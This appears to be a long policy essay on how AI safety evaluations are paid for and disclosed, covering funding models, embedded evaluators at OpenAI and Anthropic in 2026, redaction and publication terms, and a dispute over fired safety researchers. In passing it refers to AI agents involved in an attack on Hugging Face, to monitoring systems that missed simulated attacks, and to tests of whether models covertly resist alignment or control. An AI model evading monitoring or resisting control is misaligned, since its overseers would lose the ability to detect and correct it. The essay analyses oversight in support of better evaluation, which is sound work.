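Re-checking an AI evaluation might be easier than re-checking a plant's emissions in one respect, because emissions vary from day to day, while a developer can preserve the exact version of a model for a second evaluator. But the colleges in Gujarat could measure the same pollutants in the same way, whereas AI evaluators often disagree about how to test for a danger. If an administrator paid evaluators for agreeing with a re-check that used a poor test, the evaluators would learn to repeat the test's mistakes. Paying for accuracy would be safer if the administrator had planted flaws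 in the models, because the administrator would then know the right answer.

Honest reports reduced pollution in Gujarat because the regulator could act on them. If no authority can restrict an unsafe AI system, a more truthful evaluation would still inform readers but might not change what the developer does.

### Credit ratings and the companies that pay for them

Credit rating agencies estimate how likely borrowers are to repay their bonds. One agency, S&P, charged investors for its ratings until 1974, then began charging the companies that issued the bonds. Moody's was already charging issuers, so *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) could compare the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's before the switch and rose to match them afterwards. The rise occurred only for bonds with higher expected fees or lower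 credit quality, where the conflict of interest was greater.

Higher ratings aren't necessarily less accurate. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) found that after agencies started charging issuers, their default predictions became more accurate and timely relative to those of investor-paid agencies. S&P may therefore have raised some ratings because it had better information.

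More recent comparisons also suggest that the payer matters less than critics assume. In *Are investor‐paid credit ratings superior?*, Qin and Zhou (2025) compared Egan-Jones, which charges investors, with three agencies that charge issuers. Of the three, S&P was stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones, while Fitch was less strict than Egan-Jones and no more accurate.

Readers who pay for a report can also want a particular answer. Fazeli (2020) found that Egan-Jones, an investor-paid rating agency, tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields. Rules often require investors to hold more capital against poorly rated bonds, so an upgrade lets them earn the higher yield while holding less capital. American regulators have raised the same concern about investor-paid ratings, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018). A hospital that had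 already bought an AI system might similarly prefer a reassuring evaluation.

Credit ratings seem to improve when agencies with different payers compete. CFA Institute's *Can Investor-Paid Credit Rating Agencies Improve the Information Quality* (2014) summarises a study in which S&P's ratings responded more to changes in credit risk once Egan-Jones covered the same companies. Developer-paid AI evaluators might likewise be more careful if an evaluator paid by a charity tested the same model.

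*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* recounts that before the 2008 financial crisis, a bank that couldn't get a top rating for its mortgage securities from one credit rating agency could go to another. In 2008, New York's attorney general got the agencies to agree to upfront payment, which let an agency keep its fee even if it gave a poor rating. But banks could still choose their agency, so an agency that gave a poor rating risked losing the next contract.

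Charging readers creates a different problem. If one hospital pays for an evaluation and the results spread, other hospitals have little reason to pay. Cole and Cooley, in *Information Acquisition and Rating Agencies*, show that charging investors for ratings produces too little information unless something prevents this free riding. In their model, charging issuers works well if someone can force them to disclose their ratings. This suggests that developers could pay for AI evaluations, provided they can't hide the results.

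### Who funds AI evaluations now

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a 2026 study from the machine-learning conference ICML, traced every evaluation cited in 75 public system cards to its evaluator and that evaluator's funders. Developers ran 68% of the 519 evaluations themselves. There were few outside evaluators, the same ones appeared in different developers' cards, and some received funding from developers they helped to evaluate. The funding came from a small set of charities, companies and governments, and was significantly more concentrated than chance would explain.

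The 68% figure covers only the evaluations that developers cite in system cards. Outside researchers publish a lot of work elsewhere. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, for example, drew on 248 third-party sources as well as 186 reports by developers. The figure also doesn't account for how much work went into each evaluation. The funding map includes only the ties that evaluators and funders have disclosed, so it could miss some developer money. Concentrated funding means that one funder's decision could affect several evaluators, but it isn't evidence that any of them changed a finding.

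OpenAI set out its terms for outside assessors in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). It offers to pay all of them, in cash or in free use of its models, though some decline. Payment does not depend on the results, so assessors cannot earn a bonus for approving a model. They could still hope that a favorable result will lead to future work, because OpenAI decides which assessors to invite back.

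The terms of the agreement are also confidential under the contract excerpts that OpenAI published. An evaluator bound by that clause would apparently need OpenAI's permission to publish its fee. OpenAI could solve this by adding a sentence to its contracts that lets evaluators disclose who paid them and how much.

Anthropic pays Accenture directly for embedded evaluators but says funding should eventually come from "pooled or government sources", according to CNBC (2026). METR and other nonprofits plan to use their own money for similar work at Anthropic. The main alternatives to direct payment differ in both who pays the evaluator and who chooses it.

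| Arrangement | Who chooses the evaluator | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Direct payment | The developer | The developer |
| Pooled industry fund | The fund | Developers that join |
| Compulsory levy | An administrator under published rules | All developers the law covers |
| Philanthropy | Donors choose whom to fund; the developer grants access | Donors |
| Public institute | The government | Taxpayers |

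### A pooled industry fund

Koivula and Tlaie propose that AI companies pay 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund. They estimate this at $10 million to $50 million for a top company in 2025. The Frontier Model Forum would help start the fund, and an independent nonprofit would run it with advice from industry and civil society. The fund would decide who qualifies as an assessor, then choose and pay one for each assessment. Assessors would rotate after a set period with the same company.

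Even a $10 million fund would pay for up to ten moderate-assurance (AAL-2) audits at the cost estimated in *Frontier AI Auditing*. The fund would probably run out of qualified evaluators to hire before it ran out of money.

No single developer could reward an evaluator with another contract, but a large contributor might threaten to leave the fund after a harsh report, and the fund might respond by choosing gentler evaluators. Meta's Oversight Board, which hears appeals against the company's decisions on users' posts, is only partly protected from this kind of pressure. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust to support the board for six years, so it could not take that money back after an unwelcome decision, but the board still needs Meta to add money to the trust.

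Developers could start a pooled fund without waiting for a law, so it is the quickest way to separate paying evaluators from choosing them. A standing fund could also give evaluators enough steady income to train specialists. But developers that stayed out of the fund would pay nothing into it and could keep choosing their own evaluators. Those with the weakest safety claims would have the most reason to do this.

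### A compulsory levy and an administrator

A levy would prevent developers from opting out. Kalkar and colleagues propose a system that would work as follows:

1. A law requires developers to pay in advance. Fees depend on the expected work, including the number of model families, the size of any changes and the complexity of the assessment.
2. An administrator collects the money. It sits within the body that licenses evaluators but has separate governance, in which neither developers nor evaluators take part. A public body approves its budget.
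3. Licensed evaluators bid for an assessment by submitting a plan. A committee with fixed terms first rejects those without the necessary skills or security, then compares the costs of the rest.
4. If several evaluators qualify, the committee rotates the work or chooses competitively, without relying only on price.
5. The developer may object to an evaluator that has a documented conflict of interest or lacks a qualification, but may not choose a replacement.
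6. The administrator pays as the evaluator completes agreed stages of the work, whatever it concludes.

The fund would also hold a reserve for repeating tests, and neither the companies that pay into the fund nor the original evaluator could veto the reserve's use. Of all the features in these proposals, this reserve is the closest to Gujarat's re-checks. It would let the administrator do what Gujarat's regulator had not yet done by 2019.

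Other industries offer precedents for making companies pay for outside review, but fewer for having someone else choose the reviewer. American drug companies have paid fees since 1992 towards the government's review of their products. Companies listed in the United States help fund the audit regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, but hire their own auditors. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority can order an outside review at a financial firm's expense and appoint the reviewer itself, although it sometimes lets the firm appoint one. Illinois' audit law requires large AI developers to "annually retain a third party", according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, so they too will choose their own auditors.

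Under a levy, developers would have more reason to lobby the lawmakers and officials who set the fees and rules. Evaluators would need to please the levy's administrator instead of the developer. An administrator that wanted to avoid delays or lawsuits might favour the evaluators that caused the least trouble, so someone outside should check its choices. Developers would bear the direct cost, though they could pass some of it on to customers.

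Speed is the hardest part, because a bidding process that takes two months would be useless for a model due for release in six weeks. The administrator could avoid this delay by assigning an evaluator to a developer for a one- or two-year term before any particular model is ready. The evaluator would then have time to learn how the company works, but also to grow close to its staff. The committee would need its own experts to judge bids, and the few people with the right skills may already work for developers or evaluators.

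### Philanthropy

Donations let evaluators work without payment from developers. CNBC reports that METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024. METR took no payment from OpenAI for its investigation of the attack on Hugging Face.

Donors can exert pressure too, especially when evaluators depend on the same few. According to the newsletter *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, recommends where about a third of AI safety funding goes. Its co-founder Holden Karnofsky joined Anthropic in 2025. An evaluator might hesitate to criticise Anthropic if it feared offending a major funder, even though Karnofsky's new job doesn't give Anthropic control over Coefficient Giving's grants. Evaluators could reduce this risk by seeking multi-year grants from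 several unconnected donors.

A donor can approve a grant faster than a legislature can create a levy, and donors can pay for work that no developer would commission. But they can also stop giving suddenly. According to the same newsletter, the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in 2022 wiped out roughly $32 million a year in AI safety grants. An evaluator that can't count on next year's income will struggle to hire people who could earn more at a developer. Donors also subsidize developers, perhaps unintentionally, by paying for safety checks on products that the developers profit from.

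### Public institutes

Government institutes such as UK AISI don't need a developer's fees, and their staff can work on questions that no customer would pay to answer. But ministers control their budgets, and a government that wants AI companies to invest in its country may not welcome a report that delays a major release. An institute without a legal right to test also has to keep developers willing to cooperate. Taxpayers pay for the evaluations, even if most of the profit from the models goes to the companies.

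Kalkar and colleagues warn that salary caps, funding restrictions and political changes can weaken government bodies. A permanent government team could begin testing without a new contract for each model, but only if it had enough staff. A government may also have expertise that private evaluators lack for tests that depend on secret information about weapons. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* therefore proposes considering both conflicts of interest and the skills and information needed when choosing who develops each evaluation. Its options include government teams, contractors, grant-funded outsiders and the AI companies themselves.

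Institutes could also re-check private evaluators' work. An institute that repeated a random fifth of their tests would need far fewer staff than one that evaluated every model. It would also have nothing to gain by being lenient, because it doesn't compete for evaluation contracts. Developers would have to preserve the tested versions and give the institute the same access as the original evaluator. Re-checks could begin while developers still choose and pay their evaluators. Experience in Gujarat suggests that re-checks would be more effective once developers could no longer replace an evaluator for being strict.

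## Evaluators inside the company and control of their reports

METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol from outside OpenAI. In an embedded assessment, by contrast, outside evaluators work inside the developer with access similar to its staff's, so they can read internal records, question engineers and test the systems that monitor the company's AI agents. This gives them better evidence but makes their independence harder to show, because the developer supplies their laptops, decides whom they meet and treats most of what they learn as confidential. How far readers can rely on the result therefore depends heavily on what the evaluators may publish.

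### Better evidence and closer ties

Some dangers depend on how a company uses AI internally, such as which of its systems an agent can reach. A developer could copy those systems for outsiders to test, but *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* says the copy might be inaccurate and would be hard to keep up to date. Evaluators on site can also follow up on surprises more easily. When METR and Redwood Research worked inside OpenAI to investigate the Hugging Face attack, they asked how the company had compiled its data and requested a fuller set of transcripts. OpenAI let them return twice, which extended the work from two days to six.

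Other industries have long had resident inspectors. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations at least two at each nuclear plant, and federal examiners work permanently at the largest American banks. Those inspectors are public employees with legal powers, whereas AI evaluators work by invitation, and the developer can decline to invite them back.

The same paper suggests that colleagues who are not embedded periodically review the findings, to guard against evaluators growing too close to the staff. These reviewers could check only the evidence that the developer lets the embedded team share.

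### The pledges of September 2026

After the Hugging Face attack, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to let evaluators into their companies. Dario Amodei wrote that Anthropic was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators. He promised an outside team ongoing access, desks in Anthropic's offices, company laptops and permissions comparable to those of its internal risk-assessment teams. He also proposed that a developer could remove from the team's reports only information that was commercially sensitive, legally privileged, confidential to a third party or a security risk, and could not remove a finding just because it was unfavourable.

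Sam Altman said on 12 September that OpenAI would follow Anthropic, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). He promised evaluators "employee-like access". Ten days later, OpenAI published four areas for outside assessors to examine and seven principles for their work. One principle was that OpenAI should have time to fix problems before assessors publish them (Constantin, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, 2026).

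The pledges left most details open. According to CNBC, Anthropic acknowledged in September that there were no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

### Four levels of disclosure

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* describes four levels of public disclosure. At the lowest level, the public does not learn that the assessment took place. The developer risks little by inviting evaluators and can still fix the problems they find, but nobody outside the company can press it to act.

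At the next level, the evaluators name the developer and give the purpose and dates of their work, but publish no findings. Such a statement shows that an evaluation took place, although readers may take it as approval.

A summary report gives the scope, main findings, evaluators' access, limitations and recommendations, without the detailed evidence. It is quicker to write and easier to clear for publication than a full report, and a hospital manager would probably read no more than this. However, other experts cannot use it to check whether the conclusions follow from the evidence.

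A detailed report adds the methods, evidence, reasoning and unresolved questions. It takes longer to prepare, and because it contains more sensitive material, the evaluator and developer have more to disagree about. The paper recommends detailed reports at least every quarter, with a public response from the developer saying which recommendations it will adopt and how.

How much a report discloses does not determine who controls its contents. A detailed report that the developer could rewrite might be less useful to readers than a one-page report that it could not change.

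### Terms that decide what a report can say

Evaluators have editorial control when they decide what their report says, including its conclusions. A contract can grant this control in one clause and remove much of it in others, so readers need to know the individual terms.

**Fact-checking** lets the developer read a draft and point out mistakes. Evaluators who have spent three weeks in a company may well have misread a log, so this improves the report as long as they decide which corrections to accept. Fact-checking also needs a deadline, because a developer could otherwise keep checking until it had replaced the evaluated system and the findings no longer mattered.

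A developer's right to redact an evaluation report can be narrow or broad. Suppose evaluators write that a monitoring system missed 30 of 100 simulated attacks because it ignored one internal tool. Under a narrow right like the one Amodei proposed, the company could remove the tool's name but not the number of missed attacks. Under a broad right, it could remove anything not already public. Almost everything evaluators learn inside a company is not public, so a broad right is close to a veto over the report.

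OpenAI had the right to remove any non-public information from the report on the Hugging Face attack, except an agreed description of the investigation's scope and terms. The published report was still detailed and unflattering, so OpenAI evidently did not use this right fully.

Even a narrow right to withhold "commercially sensitive" findings can expand in use, because a developer could apply that label to almost any embarrassing finding. If the developer also has the last word in disputes, only its own restraint limits what it withholds.

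**A materiality statement** tells readers whether the missing information affects the conclusions, which they would otherwise have to guess. For example, "We removed two passages, and neither changes our findings" is reassuring, while "We removed the main evidence for our second finding" tells readers that they must take that finding on trust.

METR and Redwood worked under two different arrangements at OpenAI in the summer of 2026. When they reviewed OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents, OpenAI had the right to redact sensitive information, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what it had redacted, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI had broader power to redact in the Hugging Face investigation, but their report on it explained the significance of its redactions, so readers could better judge what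 they had missed.

Publishing disagreements lets the developer object without changing the report. Readers see both sides' arguments, and the evaluators keep their conclusion. This takes little effort and may reduce the pressure on evaluators to soften their wording. The practice is less fair when the developer cites confidential evidence in its reply, because the evaluators may be unable to answer in public.

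**A publication delay for repairs** keeps attackers from learning about a weakness before the company has fixed it. Like fact-checking, the delay needs an end date. METR and Redwood published their summary of the monitoring review on 22 October, ten weeks after finishing the work. OpenAI told them it had fixed every vulnerability affecting the safeguards it was using, but METR and Redwood had not verified this. A second visit to test the repairs would have let them tell readers whether those vulnerabilities were fixed.

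**An exit clause** lets the developer withdraw before the findings are published. It may require both sides to disclose the purpose and dates of the assessment, which prevents the developer from hiding the whole engagement. A careful reader would then treat the missing report as unfavourable. But the developer can still replace a detailed report with a bare statement of participation when the findings are worst. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* lists exit clauses as an option, but concludes that evaluators need a guarantee that developers cannot block their findings.

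### The terms of the 2026 engagements

METR carried out the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer's internal systems at Anthropic in March 2026. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four assessors. OpenAI's general protocols for them cover publication, time for repairs, disputes, conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. The table combines OpenAI's descriptions of the four projects, which the newsletter thezvi quotes at length, with Apollo's terms as given in that newsletter and in UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

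| Engagement | Duration and team | Access | Scope | Redaction | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, March | Three weeks; one person | On site, with direct tests of internal systems | Part of the monitoring of internal AI agents | Sensitive details | METR's later *Frontier Risk Report* used the findings without needing Anthropic's approval |
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, 21 July to 11 August | Three weeks; two people | Code, documents and some technical staff, under escort | Monitoring of internal AI agents | Sensitive information; evaluators could not disclose redactions | Broad public summary; OpenAI received the full 61 pages |
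| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, Hugging Face investigation | Six days on site; three people | Transcripts and other data; no queries to the model involved | Agents' behaviour during the attack | Any non-public information beyond the agreed scope and terms | Detailed report |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI, announced November | Four months; six people | Selected models, code, training data, monitoring records and approved staff | Whether models covertly resist alignment or control | Confidential information, including evidence, but not because a finding is unfavourable | Two reports, which may explain the effect of redactions |
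| METR at OpenAI, announced November | First phase, on one training run | Saved versions of the model, and training, test and monitoring records | Misbehaviour that OpenAI's own tests may have missed | OpenAI's general protocols | Under the general protocols |
| Transluce at OpenAI, announced November | Six weeks; about eight more intended in early 2027 | Selected models, tests, results and approved staff | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | OpenAI's general protocols | No public results on internal-only models |
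| Goodfire at OpenAI, announced November | First phase, with embedded researchers | Models' internal workings | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | OpenAI's general protocols | Findings as the work progresses |

Apollo's terms are a clear improvement on those OpenAI described a year earlier. In November 2025, OpenAI said that it reviewed and approved outside assessors' publications for confidentiality and accuracy. One sample contract clause required written approval before any publication, and another treated the assessor's own work as confidential. A third ended confidentiality after two years, except for trade secrets, but few readers would still care about the model by then. Under the 2026 agreement, Apollo can publish its own conclusions, and OpenAI has agreed not to withhold data merely because they might be unfavourable.

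OpenAI can still limit the evidence that Apollo publishes. If Apollo concluded that a model had never tried to evade monitoring and OpenAI removed the supporting transcripts, readers who trust Apollo's past work might still accept the conclusion, but no outside expert could check it. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits "meta-transparency" and describes OpenAI's agreement to it as an essential part of the pilot.

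The ban on publishing Transluce's results for models that only OpenAI's staff use leaves outsiders with no way to learn about those models. Anyone can test a model once it is on sale, but not while it is internal. Its agents may still cause harm outside the company, as the Hugging Face attack showed.

Goodfire's project looks less like an assessment than the others. OpenAI says its own researchers are the main audience for the findings, and debugging a training run helps to build a model rather than check a claim about it. According to a report in The Information relayed by thezvi, OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but the possibility of another offer gives it a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI.

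### How far the agreements meet the pledges

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, argues that OpenAI's assessors have very narrow access, much less than employees have. She told NPR that only two of the four groups seem able to talk to staff (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Boise State Public Radio, 2026). None of the four can use OpenAI's internal Slack, where employees discuss their work. Von Arx values interviews because employees "help you find your blind spots".

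Access to Slack matters for a similar reason. Evaluators can only request documents they know to ask for, but by reading ordinary messages they might find a problem that no document mentions. Companies have legitimate reasons to hesitate, since the channels also contain personal information and business plans. They could instead open only the channels that deal with safety, or let evaluators search the archive under supervision.

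Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI often approves the members of the research teams and the staff they may meet. OpenAI can also withhold information from Apollo on grounds of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property. The magazine's parent company has sued OpenAI, so readers have some reason to discount the article's overall verdict, but not most of the terms it reports, which come from announcements by OpenAI and the assessors.

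METR's project shows the gap most precisely because METR had published what it wanted. In October, it proposed a broad survey of misalignment in which evaluators would ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote to its announcement that the agreed scope is "less expansive". The project covers OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model learns from rewards, and METR can set its own priorities within that run. A second METR assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, still depended on the two sides agreeing on its scope.

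thezvi adds that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. This is a serious omission, because Amodei had presented such checks as a main purpose of embedded evaluators. A team could establish that a model rarely misbehaves in tests without learning whether managers had ignored a warning before releasing it.

OpenAI describes the agreements as a first phase. Its spokesperson told NPR that the company expects to deepen these relationships and that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet. Assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list, and can seek official statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the company was giving "deep access" to some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models. OpenAI also says it designed its protocols with advice from the assessors.

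According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI linked the agreements to its commitments under the White House accord. The agreements probably satisfy the accord, which calls only for an independent external auditor or evaluator, but Altman had promised more. "Employee-like" access doesn't have to mean access to everything, since most employees don't have that either. A fair comparison is with OpenAI's own alignment researchers. Apollo will see much of the code and data they would use to study the same question, but they would not normally need the company's permission to talk to a colleague.

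Nightingale's researchers have also warned that the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). An inconclusive report would be disappointing but not necessarily misleading, because Apollo says its reports will list the questions it could not assess. Readers should therefore be able to tell whether Apollo found no problem or was unable to check.

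Anthropic's pledge is harder to judge. The company announced in September that it would embed staff from Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, to test its models' safeguards and check whether the models behave in line with human values. In October, CNBC reported that Anthropic was still discussing a pilot of "elements" of embedded evaluation with METR and other nonprofits. METR published an assessment of Anthropic in November, but one assessment does not amount to the ongoing access that Amodei promised. The arrangement with Accenture may give evaluators good access but leave doubts about their independence, because Anthropic pays Accenture and already does business with it.

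### Whether employees will speak to evaluators

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been its main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. In a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI told him it was firing him for how he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. He said that "talking to METR was my job" and believed the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

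Balesni said that OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied. In a letter to OpenAI's safety bodies, the three researchers said Balesni had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

OpenAI rejects this account. It said an investigation found that all three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the breach of trust went beyond what their letter described. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* quotes its statement that it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. OpenAI also said it remained committed to embedded assessors and that many of its researchers already worked with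 outside safety organisations.

The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. OpenAI has not said what information the researchers mishandled, and it may have good legal or personal reasons for keeping that private. The researchers can describe only what OpenAI told them. One of their fears has not come true, because OpenAI did not end its relationship with METR.

The effect on evaluations depends more on what the remaining staff believe than on who is right. Balesni said that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried about searches of their personal phones. thezvi noted in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that people still at OpenAI had not commented. Some may agree with the company and others may be afraid, but an outsider cannot tell which.

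Employees' fear of talking could greatly reduce what an evaluator learns. Suppose 5 of 100 employees know about a serious problem and an evaluator interviews 10 at random. The evaluator has about a 42% chance of interviewing at least one who knows. If four of the five are too frightened to talk, the chance of interviewing the one who will is only 10%.

Letting the company choose the ten interviewees could make the result better or worse. OpenAI knows which employees understand a system, so it could send the evaluator to all five or make sure the evaluator meets none of them. Apollo can suggest people to interview, which gives it some protection. Its reports would be more informative if they included the number of its suggestions that OpenAI accepted.

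Employees on the approved list have permission to talk to Apollo, so they have less reason to fear being accused of leaking. But if someone who is not on the list approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. An employee with a complaint about a manager is unlikely to go ahead on those terms.

A written rule on what staff may tell evaluators would help whichever account of the dismissals is true. It would reassure cautious employees if OpenAI's policies were already as clear as the company says, and would clarify the rules for the future if they were not. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* also suggests that the contract preserve whistleblowing rights, so that employees and evaluators know that confidentiality does not override their legal protections.

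### When the company declines to confirm a statement

Apollo may publish information from its conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it, which the agreement calls attestation, or if Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

The confirmation rule has a reasonable purpose, since employees can be wrong and an engineer may describe a plan that the company later dropped. Confirmation also turns a private remark into an official statement, which makes it harder for OpenAI to blame a misunderstanding if the statement is false. Apollo can still use conversations it cannot publish, because a remark may lead it to records that prove the same point.

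A refusal is hard to interpret. OpenAI might decline because the statement is false, because it would reveal a secret, or because it is true and embarrassing. It may also be cautious for legal reasons, since California sued the company in November over a series of incidents and the state's lawyers could use a formal admission in court.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that employees make 100 statements to an evaluator, 60 reassuring and 40 worrying, and that 90% of each kind are accurate. A candid company declines to confirm the 10 inaccurate statements and 7 accurate ones that contain real secrets, 4 reassuring and 3 worrying. A secretive company declines to confirm the same 17 and another 15 that are accurate but embarrassing.

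Only 3 of the 17 refusals (18%) at the candid company hide an accurate worrying statement, compared with 18 of the 32 (56%) at the secretive company. A reader who thinks the company is equally likely to be candid or secretive, and learns of one refusal, should put the chance that it hides such a statement at 43%. Before the refusal the chance was 36%, the share of all the employees' statements that were both accurate and worrying, so a single refusal is weak evidence of a cover-up.

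The number of refusals is more informative, because 32 refusals in 100 requests would look suspicious next to 17 in 100. Apollo could publish how many statements it asked OpenAI to confirm, how many OpenAI declined to confirm, and what subjects the declined statements covered. "OpenAI declined to confirm 6 of 9 statements about monitoring" would suggest a problem in one area without revealing the statements' content. Apollo should count an unanswered request as a refusal after a fixed time, since OpenAI could otherwise keep refusals out of the count by never replying.

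These figures would still omit statements that Apollo never submitted. Apollo has to tell OpenAI what it heard in order to ask for confirmation, and if only three people on the approved list work on monitoring, OpenAI could easily guess who said it. Apollo might therefore hold back a remark to protect the person who made it, and an employee who foresees this might never make it. Evaluators could reduce this risk by asking several employees the same question and submitting only what more than one of them said.

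### Publication rights and voluntary access

Developers have real reasons to resist strict publication terms. A court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach, and courts could do the same with evaluators' notes. As long as embedded assessments are voluntary, companies that take part risk lawsuits and bad publicity that they could avoid by refusing.

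Evaluators may be able to assess more safety claims if they let developers block their reports, but the public may then never see the findings. In the earlier example of 300 unsound claims, the independent evaluator detects 70% of those it assesses. Suppose developers would accept strict terms, with no power to block the report, for only 120 of the 300. The evaluator would find 84 unsound claims, and the public would learn about all of them. With an exit clause that let them block reports, developers might accept an assessment of all 300. The evaluator would then find 210 unsound claims, but developers could block every report.

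Strict terms would therefore inform the public better, while an exit clause would give developers more chances to repair their systems, which helps only if they make the repairs. METR's experience at Anthropic is encouraging, because the company acted quickly on some serious findings. But METR's public report describes no formal procedure for escalating a finding if Anthropic had refused to act on it.

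If developers had to announce every assessment, readers could more easily notice a blocked report, as they could with compulsory registration. But developers would also find the exit clause less attractive, and might then be as reluctant to take part as they would be under strict terms.

Evaluators can improve their bargaining position by publishing their standard terms before they negotiate. Readers could then see what a developer had refused, as they could when OpenAI agreed to less than METR had proposed. A developer that turned down terms its rivals had accepted would also have to explain why. This works best when evaluators agree on terms, because otherwise a developer can choose whichever evaluator asks for least.

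The independent check that McCaslin and colleagues propose for chemical and biological tests would also work here for evidence too sensitive to publish. A government institute that had read all 61 pages of the monitoring review could have told readers whether the redactions hid anything important. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* also proposes that evaluators take serious unresolved concerns to the developer's board or a similar body and, as the practice matures, to a government authority. Someone able to act on the evidence would then see it, even if the public never did.

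Of all the terms in their agreements, evaluators have the least reason to give up the right to describe the limits of their own work. They can say that they could not interview a certain team, or that a redaction removed their main evidence, without revealing any secret. METR and Redwood accepted a weaker term in their monitoring review and said they expected more transparency in future evaluations. Apollo obtained the full right from OpenAI a few months later, so other evaluators can now ask for the same.
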